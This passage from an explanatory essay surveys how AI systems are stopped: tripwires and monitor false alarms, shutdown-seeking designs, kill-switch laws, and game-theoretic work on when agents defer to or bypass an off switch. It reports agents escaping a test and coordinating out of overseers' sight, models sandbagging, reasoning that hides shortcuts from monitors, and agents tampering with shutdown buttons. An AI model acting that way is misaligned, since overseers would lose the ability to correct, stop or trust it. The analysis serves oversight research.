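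People can have influence without being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many countries they have protected their pensions by voting. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments that no longer depended on citizens' work would have little incentive to keep representing them. Pensioners also have support from workers who expect to retire and want the same treatment. Still, laws and voting habits can last long after the conditions that produced them, and people could use that time to tax AI companies or distribute ownership of them.

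*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Withdrawing models or halting training runs would interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to prevent this, because those who resist replacing people will lose out to those who do not. This is a forecast, and the century of steady labour income they cite shows no decline yet.

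The same competition affects how much it costs to stop using an AI. The benefits office could keep its 200 caseworkers in practice and switch its AI off whenever it liked, but it would be paying 200 salaries for work the AI does for less. A government might decide this was worth the money, but a private insurer would find that much harder if its competitors had already let their staff go.

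## Tripwires and the decision to stop

On almost any day, the manager of that benefits office would have a good reason to leave the AI running. The evidence of danger would be incomplete, stopping would certainly cause delays for claimants, and waiting until tomorrow would seem safe enough. One remedy is to decide in advance, while nobody is under pressure, what would be bad enough to justify a stop.

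A *tripwire* is a condition, fixed in advance, that triggers a stop or a review when it is met. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described tripwires as mechanisms that test an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they detect dangerous activity. A milder kind only alerts a person, who then decides whether to stop the system.

### What can set it off

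Capability tripwires depend on what a system can do, whether or not it has ever done it. For example, a developer might decide not to release any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks in which they commit to delaying or withholding dangerous models, though Perez notes that none of these provides for halting a model that is already running. A capability tripwire can trigger before anyone is harmed, but only if somebody thinks of the right test and the model does its best on it. Researchers have trained a model to hide an ability unless it saw a password, so a model that appears safe on a test may have failed it on purpose.

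Other tripwires depend on behaviour, such as an attempt to copy the system's weights or switch off its monitor. These don't require anyone to guess how capable the system is, but they go off only once something has started to go wrong. They may not go off at all if an agent drifts away from its task in small steps that each look sensible. Dhodapkar and Pishori, whom Perez cites, report an encouraging result on drift: their monitor caught 94.7% of violations in their tests, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

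A tripwire can also respond when an expected signal doesn't arrive. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a train that had stopped on the line walked back and laid small explosive charges on the rails. The driver of the next train had to stop when one went off, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who suggests a modern version using fail-closed chips that would need a message from the authorities every minute. Such a tripwire works even if nobody has recognised the danger. But it responds to a cut cable the same way as to a rogue system, and it misses any system that misbehaves while staying in contact.

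Whatever the condition is, either a machine or a person can order the stop. A machine is faster, which matters if a trading agent can sell a whole portfolio before its owner has read the first confirmation. It will also order the stop regardless of anyone's arguments or the prospect of another day's profit. But it would shut down a hospital's scheduling system even in the middle of an emergency. A person would take the emergency into account, but people are bad at watching for very rare events, and they tend to defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong.

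One compromise is for the tripwire to pause the system immediately and for a person to approve any restart, so that the system stays off if nobody is paying attention. Whether people would tolerate this depends mainly on how often false alarms occur.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs a large number of AI agents, and on one agent-day in 10,000 (an agent-day is one agent working for one day) an agent makes a real attempt to escape its controls. The company has a good monitor, which catches 95% of real attempts and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of innocent agent-days. A million agent-days will then contain 100 real attempts, and the monitor will catch 95 of them. The other 999,900 agent-days are innocent and will produce about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

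$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times0.0001}{0.95\times0.0001+0.001\times0.9999}\approx0.087$$

or about 9%. The monitor is right about 99.9% of innocent agent-days, but there are so many of them that its few mistakes outnumber the real attempts.

These rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Agent-days with a real attempt | False alarms on innocent agent-days | Share of alarms that are real |
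|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The last row shows how making AI safer can make a monitor's alarms less reliable. If better training makes real attempts ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, more than 99% of its alarms will be false, and its operators will have good reason to start ignoring them.

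With 100,000 agents at work, the original rates give about 110 alarms a day, of which ten out of eleven are false. If a person needs half an hour to check each one, that is 55 hours of work a day, or seven full-time reviewers. A company could afford seven reviewers, but keeping them alert is harder. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms correctly showed high pressure in the equipment, but the operators blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes. The pressure came from a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

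A 9% chance that an attempt is real can still justify a stop. The rule from bargaining theory is that stopping is worthwhile if the probability of damage times its size exceeds the cost of stopping, so at 9% the damage must be more than about 11.5 times the cost. If interrupting one agent costs 50 dollars, the company should do it whenever a real attempt would cause more than about 580 dollars of damage. If stopping all 100,000 agents costs 1 million dollars, the threshold is about 11.5 million. An automatic tripwire is therefore much easier to justify if it pauses only the agent that set it off, although that would do little good if the agents were working together.

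If a second monitor is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, counting only the alarms that both raise increases the share that are real from 9% to 99%, while still catching 90% of real attempts. But two monitors trained in similar ways may well make similar mistakes. If the second monitor also raises half of the first's false alarms, only about 15% of the alarms that both raise will be real.

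Another approach is to choose a condition that innocent systems almost never meet. Sending a message through a channel nobody gave the agent, for example, is much harder to explain innocently than reading an unusual file, which an agent might do for many reasons.

### An AI whose main goal is to be shut down

The calculation also assumes that the agents aren't trying to avoid the monitor. If they were, its 95% success rate in tests might mean very little. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers getting round this by building an AI whose main goal is to be shut down, which would then have no reason to hide from the tripwire. When it couldn't achieve that goal, it would pursue a second one, doing whatever work its owners wanted.

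The AI would run inside two sandboxes (closed-off software environments), one within the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, and just outside it is a button that shuts the AI down. The outer one is as strong as its designers can make it. An AI of modest ability can't get out of the inner sandbox, so it keeps working, but a more capable one breaks out and presses the button. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve on a boiler, which opens automatically at a certain pressure.

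The difficult part is making sure that any dangerous ability would let the AI open the inner sandbox. For unrestricted internet access, Conitzer suggests a public website that shuts the AI down if it visits even once. The AI would know about the site, so if it gained internet access, its first aim would be to go there. For the ability to manipulate people, the tripwire could be puzzles about what others are thinking that are easier than real manipulation.

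Conitzer then sets out what would have to be true for the scheme to guarantee safety:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers build and test an AI at such a lower level before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI breaks out and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AI.

If all four conditions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. Suppose ability runs from 1 to 10, and an AI can reach the button at 5 and becomes dangerous at 8. A developer who builds a 6 will see it shut itself down and will go no further. But a dangerous AI still gets built if a developer jumps straight from 4 to 8 and so gets no warning, or sees the 6 shut down and builds an 8 anyway.

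Each assumption is strong. Training might not give an AI the goal its developers meant it to have. Even an AI that does want to be shut down might first finish its other work, or make large changes to the world so that nothing could prevent the shutdown. An AI might also do useful work for years, until people could hardly manage without it, and then find a way to reach the button. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

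The fourth assumption, which is about people, seems the least likely to hold. A company whose model keeps shutting itself down has a product that doesn't work, and the easiest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox slightly. Conitzer expects this temptation and warns that developers could end up competing over who is comfortable with the bigger risk. The scheme makes the stop automatic, but people still decide whether to restart, under the same commercial pressure.

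### How a tripwire goes quiet

An alarm is not much use to an AI's overseers if it alerts only someone else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the alarm went off at Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

Hugging Face could protect its own machines but could not stop the agents, and OpenAI, which could have stopped them, did not yet know that it needed to. A later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised by Perez, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so a tripwire on any message between them would have raised almost no false alarms,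 though it would have caught these messages only if the monitor covered the channel the agents found.

Not knowing the source also makes it harder to choose a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else was responsible. If several AI companies had been running tests in July, a government that wanted to stop the attack at its source would have had to choose between shutting them all down and waiting for one to admit responsibility.

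A tripwire can also fail to trigger because training has removed the signal it relies on. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

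Anyone who only counted confessions would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. Google used the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That rule is sensible but may not be enough. A developer who retrains a model every time its reasoning sets off an alarm, and stops when the alarms stop, could select for models that leave confessions out of their reasoning without ever penalising the text directly.

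### Who stops harmful AI in practice

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, for evidence of how people have stopped AI systems. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Dropping those in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

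In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

What most people imagine as a "kill switch" therefore accounts for only 13% of the stops. Perez also asked what had been missing in the incidents without a stop. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but somebody would first have had to create the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) for it.

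The 80% is less alarming than it looks. The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented any harm would probably not appear in it. Many of the incidents also involve deepfakes or false information, which do their damage once they have spread, and it isn't obvious what stopping the system would mean by then. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. When a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of use within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop.

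The classification was also rough. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but always answering "nothing" would have matched the final results just as often. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The finding about legal authority depends heavily on counting deepfakes on online platforms as a legal gap rather than a technical one.

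The pattern is different for systems that acted on their own over several steps, the kind that might resist being stopped. Technology was the missing element in 30 of these 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 were vehicles or robots, and only six were software agents, so this is weak evidence about an AI running in a data centre. Perez found just two incidents in which a system seemed to resist an attempt to stop or correct it. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The July break-in at Hugging Face came too late to be in the data.

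The 340 unused stops are the hardest to fix with better equipment. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man whose clothing had caught in the steps. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to press the button. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed it within about two minutes. One case proves little, but it suggests that people can learn to use a stop and that labeling the button isn't enough.

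Training and clear rules are not always enough either. If a plane is coming in to land too fast or too high, the approach counts as unstable, and the pilot is supposed to climb away and try again. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation finding that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they have a tripwire, full authority to act on it and practice in the manoeuvre. Most of the other 97% presumably land without an accident, and each safe landing makes the rule look a little more like a formality.

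An AI company would also have commercial reasons to carry on. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where one would be easy to build, because shutting down costs them money and lets competitors get ahead.

### Kill-switch laws

If companies won't stop their own systems, governments could force them to. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven: two each from China and South Korea, and one each from the European Union, Vietnam and California. Only the EU's law, Vietnam's and one of South Korea's provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or its use. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, the developer has to fix, suspend or recall the system, and a government agency can also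 require this.

Congress has not passed anything comparable. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. Congressman Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. It applies to models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

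The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least 100 million dollars of damage.
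- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, that is about 15 times its daily revenue from the models.

These tripwires all concern behaviour, and the Secretary has to find that one has already been triggered. A model with a dangerous ability that it had never used would not qualify. Claude Fable 5 probably would not have qualified in June 2026 either, since the government was worried about what people might do with it. The bill would also do little about the agent in the Brown University example. The mid-sized firm running the agent would earn too little to be covered, and the developer, which might well be covered, had no control over the agent.

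The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without an exclusion like this, companies would have to report every model that misbehaved in a safety test, and some might test less. But OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies, and that could take longer than the four days it took to identify the agents.

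The bill was still in committee in mid-September. That month Senator John Kennedy was preparing his own kill-switch bill, but Stanciuc reported no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills in the Senate (*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). In November Feldgoise and colleagues still described the American measures as proposals.

California has moved a little further. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. On 18 September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he revived the idea in an executive order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), though the order does not yet require any company to build anything. Five days later he named four experts to advise on the recommendations the order calls for. *Newsom Names AI Experts to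 Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the proposals under consideration include a mandatory emergency shutoff and independent inspectors inside AI companies. The inspectors might matter more, because a shutoff is useless unless someone willing to use it learns that something is wrong.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The quotation in the title continues "created in the US", and it fairly summarizes the problem for a country whose companies do not run the most capable models. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Such an agreement would establish a shared principle but would not provide a kill switch.

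The EU's AI Act is already law. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A business that uses such a system must also suspend it if there is reason to think the system presents a risk. But the Act does not specify what evidence justifies pressing the button or what happens if nobody presses it in time, and no public authority may press it. Separately, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies chatbots and agents. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

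### When stopping does the damage

Article 14 also requires that the system halt in a "safe state", which some machines cannot easily reach. A running chemical plant keeps hot, pressurised and reactive material in balance. If someone cuts the power, a reaction may run out of control or a vessel may burst. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown in advance as a series of steps, which trained operators carry out. An AI agent that manages a company's payments or a city's water supply could pose a similar problem, because if it stops halfway through a task, it will have sent only some of its instructions.

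Even a system that has stopped safely may not stay safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, which was the obvious safe step and the one railway instructions directed, but they didn't know the brakes depended on it. Nobody started another locomotive, so the air slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

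The American bill partly allows for this. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights so that a mistaken shutdown would not destroy the model.

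A stop can also be wrongful because there was no danger. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A court blocked the order, finding that officials had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced it with one that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf, the number of deepwater drilling permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the June 2026 order, which it thought had taken a service from hundreds of millions of people over a narrow and already known weakness.

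Under the kill-switch bill, a company that thought an order was wrong would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would be denied, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. This is harsh on a company that turns out to be right, and the bill offers it no compensation. But letting a company keep a system running while it argues would be much worse if the system was out of control. A few days offline are usually recoverable, at least while users still have another way to do the work.

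Another reason to be careful about making stops easy is that the wrong people may use them. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, and it also deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. An overseer's stop command has to be simple enough to use in a hurry but hard for an impostor to imitate, and each requirement makes the other harder to meet.

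Wrongful stops would do less harm if everyone knew how to end them. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. They could act quickly partly because grounding an aircraft is a familiar procedure that includes a way to return it to service. The US regulator lifted its ban in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the regulator had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it flew again. Like the existing AI rules, the kill-switch bill does not specify what a company would have to fix to get an order lifted.

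## When an agent would let itself be switched off

A stop order is much easier to carry out if the AI system doesn't resist it. *Deference* is an agent's choice to leave the decision to continue or stop with its overseer. The best-known argument that an agent could have a reason to defer comes from *The Off-Switch Game*, the 2017 paper that compared switching off an advanced AI system to beating AlphaGo. In this argument, the agent is trying to do what its overseer wants but is unsure what that is, so it could have a reason to defer even without threats or a rule about obedience.

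### Act, stop or ask

In the game, an AI agent is considering a single action, and a human can press its off switch. Suppose the agent works for a company and could cancel a batch of supplier contracts. The action's value to the human is $U$, which is +10 if nobody needed the contracts and −20 if somebody did. The human knows which it is. The agent does not, but it scores every outcome by the human's $U$. It moves first and has three options:

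- Act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth $U$.
- Switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- Defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, which is worth $U$, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

A perfectly rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Deferring therefore gets the better of $U$ and 0 every time, and its expected value (the average, weighted by the agent's probabilities) is $E[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, its average can't be less than the average of either:

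$$E[\max(U,0)]\;\geq\;\max(E[U],\,0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the agent can do without asking. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks good and bad results are both possible.

If the agent gives the good result a probability of 0.7, acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human blocks the bad case. The agent therefore does better by deferring, even though it could disable its switch without penalty and expects the action to do more good than harm.

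### Overseers who make mistakes

Real overseers sometimes allow harmful actions and block useful ones. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth 7(1 − $e$) − 6$e$, or 7 − 13$e$. This beats acting as long as $e$ is below 6/13, or about 46%, so even a fairly poor overseer is worth asking. But the limit falls sharply if the agent becomes more confident that the action is good:

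| | 70% sure of +10 | 99% sure of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 1 | 9.7 |
| Deferring to a human who never errs | 7 | 9.9 |
| Deferring to a human who errs with probability $e$ | 7 − 13$e$ | 9.9 − 10.1$e$ |
| Deferring is best while $e$ is below | 46% | 2% |

A better-informed agent thus has less reason to defer, even if its overseer is as good as before. At 99%, an overseer can add at most 0.2 by preventing harm, and a few wrongly blocked actions lose more than that. An agent that is certain of $U$ has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. A much more capable AI system might see its overseers in a similar way.

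Deference also requires the human's decision to depend on $U$. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth 0.5, which is less than acting. The agent would then have as much reason to guard against the human as against an accidental shutdown.

The original analysis of human error assumed that the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both assumptions. They showed that five numbers are enough for any beliefs and any pattern of errors: the probability $p$ that the action is good, the average gain $G$ if it is good, the average loss $L$ if it is bad, and the probabilities $r_{\text{good}}$ and $r_{\text{bad}}$ that the human decides correctly in each case. Then

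$$\text{value of deferring}=p\,r_{\text{good}}\,G-(1-p)(1-r_{\text{bad}})\,L$$

Separating the two kinds of error leads to the awkward result that an agent may defer to a lax overseer but bypass a strict one. Suppose the lax overseer never blocks a good action but lets through 90% of the bad ones, while the strict overseer catches every bad action but blocks 5% of the good ones. If the agent is 99% sure its action is good, deferring to the lax overseer is worth 9.72, acting without asking is worth 9.7, and deferring to the strict overseer is worth about 9.4.

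Bypassing the strict overseer is good for the human too if the agent is right to be 99% sure. But if the agent is overconfident and the true probability is 70%, bypassing it gets the human 1 instead of 6.65. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's more general 2018 result that an agent with wrong initial beliefs about people's values or rationality can keep resisting correction, even inside the framework meant to prevent this.

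### The price of keeping an agent unsure

An obvious remedy is to build agents that stay unsure of what people want. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, tested this in 1,000 simulations. In each, an agent tried to infer a simulated human's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Agents that settled on a single best estimate never deferred to the human, but those that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, even if they only roughly approximated it.

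Doubt also makes an agent less useful. If a designer makes the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, it waits for permission when it should act, or gives up on good actions. *The Off-Switch Game* finds that this loss grows with the number of actions the agent has to choose between, so adding doubt may reduce usefulness most in the most versatile systems.

The game also assumes that asking takes none of the human's time or attention. If each question took up time and attention worth 0.5 to the human, deferring would still be the best choice for the agent that is 70% sure, but the agent that is 99% sure would stop asking, because deferring to even a perfect overseer adds only 0.2. An overseer who finds the questions tiresome therefore gives the agent a reason to stop asking.

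Another assumption is that the agent can learn about $U$ only from the human. If it could disable the switch, find out whether anybody needed the contracts, and then decide, it would get the full 7, whereas deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.7. The 2017 paper acknowledges this limitation, which matters more as agents get better at research.

Some of the human errors that make an agent less willing to defer may come from how developers collect training data. Developers commonly show people two answers and make them pick the better one. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who finds one answer kinder and the other more accurate may be unable to rank them, and may choose differently on different days. An agent that learns from these choices will treat a reasonable person as unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that two answers are not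 comparable.

### When neither side knows everything

The human in the original game knows everything relevant, but the overseer of a very capable AI system would not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each side some private information and still assumes that both want the same thing. In this version, an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

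In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

| | Old-style code | New-style code |
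|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she says no, and +2 on version 2.0, so she says yes. Always asking is worth 1 overall.

They do better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is new-style and prevent the crash. This policy is worth 1.75, and no other does better. If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had written, always asking would again be optimal and worth 2.

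Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Limited communication can also reduce deference.

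By assumption, all this bypassing benefits the human. Garber and colleagues still worry about it, partly because a score people write down for an AI system rarely captures everything they care about. They also consider a person who draws no conclusions from being asked by the assistant. More information can make this person's decisions worse, so even a well-meaning assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed.

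An overseer with little understanding can still be useful. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a repeated game in which the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or intervene. The human can intervene only when the agent asks. In one simulation, the agent had to cross a grid containing lava. The simulated human did not know the agent's destination and intervened by picking at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to intervene there, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava.

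They also prove that, under certain conditions, extra independence that benefits the agent can't harm the human. The main condition is that a single shared score reflects every gain or loss either side makes by changing its own behaviour. They treat this as something for designers to build in, so the proof doesn't cover an agent whose incentives already conflict with the human's.

### Agents that would tamper with the button

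In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He does not assume that the agent shares its overseer's goals. He proves three theorems about how hard such an agent is to design.

One theorem shows that an agent will try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the shutdown, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the shutdown. For example, suppose an agent scores its future at 10 if the button isn't pressed and 4 if it is, and the chance of a press is 50%. Its expected score is 7 if it leaves the button alone. If tampering cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score rises to 9.4, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 2.4 to tamper. The theorem depends on several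 conditions. The most disputed is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering and not about the tampering itself.

An agent that was exactly indifferent to the button would leave it alone, but Thornley also shows that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often not be indifferent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down now and working another hour to earn 100 dollars. If it prefers more money to less and can rank any two outcomes, raising the pay to 101 dollars will make it prefer working to shutting down. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed to avoid relying on indifference by making shutdown the AI's main goal, as Conitzer's safety-valve scheme also does.

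The remaining theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent would gain 1 unit of utility a day forever if it prevented a permanent shutdown tonight. If it values each day at 90% of the day before, those future gains are worth 9 today. At 99% they are worth 99, and at 99.9% they are worth 999. Developers want agents that can work patiently on long projects, so they could strengthen this incentive without meaning to.

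In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would otherwise prefer to keep running might prefer to stop when asked, because the request is evidence that something is wrong. An agent that cares about human preferences also has a reason to comply.

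In the off-switch game, whether an agent obeys an order to stop depends partly on how often its overseer errs. If the agent is 99% sure its action is good and the overseer errs 1% of the time, the order raises the probability of a bad result from 1% to 50%. Continuing is then worth −5, so the agent stops. If the overseer errs 5% of the time, the order raises the probability to only 16%. Continuing is still worth about 5, so the agent would disobey.

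Thorstad's argument is stronger for catastrophes. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and the agent values it at −1,000,000. An order to stop from the overseer who errs 5% of the time then lowers the value of continuing to about −9, so the agent stops. But it stops only because it counts the disaster as an enormous loss. Thorstad thinks an agent that doesn't always do what people want is still very different from one that ignores emphatic warnings of catastrophe. He may be right, but his argument does not show that training will produce agents that care enough about catastrophes to stop.

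Thornley's own proposal is to train agents to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, and to compare only outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues in which simulated agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The agents learned to choose long and short games almost equally often, and to collect coins efficiently in both.

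Thorstad objects that such an agent will choose the short game about half the time, even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. This is a drawback whenever the agent can affect how long it runs, but a preference for running longer would give it a reason to tamper.

### Putting the stop command first

A simpler idea is to give an agent a large bonus for obeying stop commands. Benavoli and colleagues show why no fixed bonus is always enough. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, the agent will obey when disobeying would let it finish nine more tasks, but not when it could finish eleven. A bigger bonus takes more tasks to outweigh, but the number of tasks can keep growing. An infinite bonus makes the agent useless, because infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 3, so the agent no longer prefers good work to bad.

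Their solution is to keep two scores and rank one above the other. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the command, and considers its tasks only to break ties. Just as later letters can't make up for a difference in the first when words are put in alphabetical order, no number of tasks can outweigh a stop command. If two options both comply, the agent still picks the more useful one.

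The top score has to depend on the overseer's command, because stopping complies only when the command is to stop. An agent trained on examples that leave out the command would learn to prefer whichever outcome was more common in them. It might then try to stay on, or to get itself shut down, regardless of the command. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the ranking in and having the agent learn only the value of its tasks from data. They leave open how to do this in a real system.

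An agent that ranks its goals strictly also handles small risks badly. If "do not kill" came above everything else, the agent might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries some chance of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think a stop command is easier to rank first because its meaning is fairly clear. But an agent that was unsure whether it would receive the next command might neglect all its work to make its connection very slightly more reliable.

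A more serious gap is that in their model the agent chooses how to act after the overseer has already given the command. An agent could obey every command and still hide bad news that would have prompted another. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they do not deal with decisions over time, including an agent accepting a loss now so that it can manipulate the button later.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds messages from the agent to the partially observable game in order to define truthfulness. It also gives the agent a small set of separate scores that take account of whether the off switch still works, among other things. It proves that these additions are enough to make the agent accept correction in a single round, provided the agent really has those scores.

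### When the agent wants something else

The original result depends on the agent wanting what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem. Suppose cancelling the contracts is worth 5 to the agent whether or not anybody needed them. Deferring to a perfect overseer who blocks the cancellation 30% of the time is then worth only 3.5. The agent never does better by deferring, and making it more uncertain about what the human wants does not help, because what the human wants doesn't affect its payoff.

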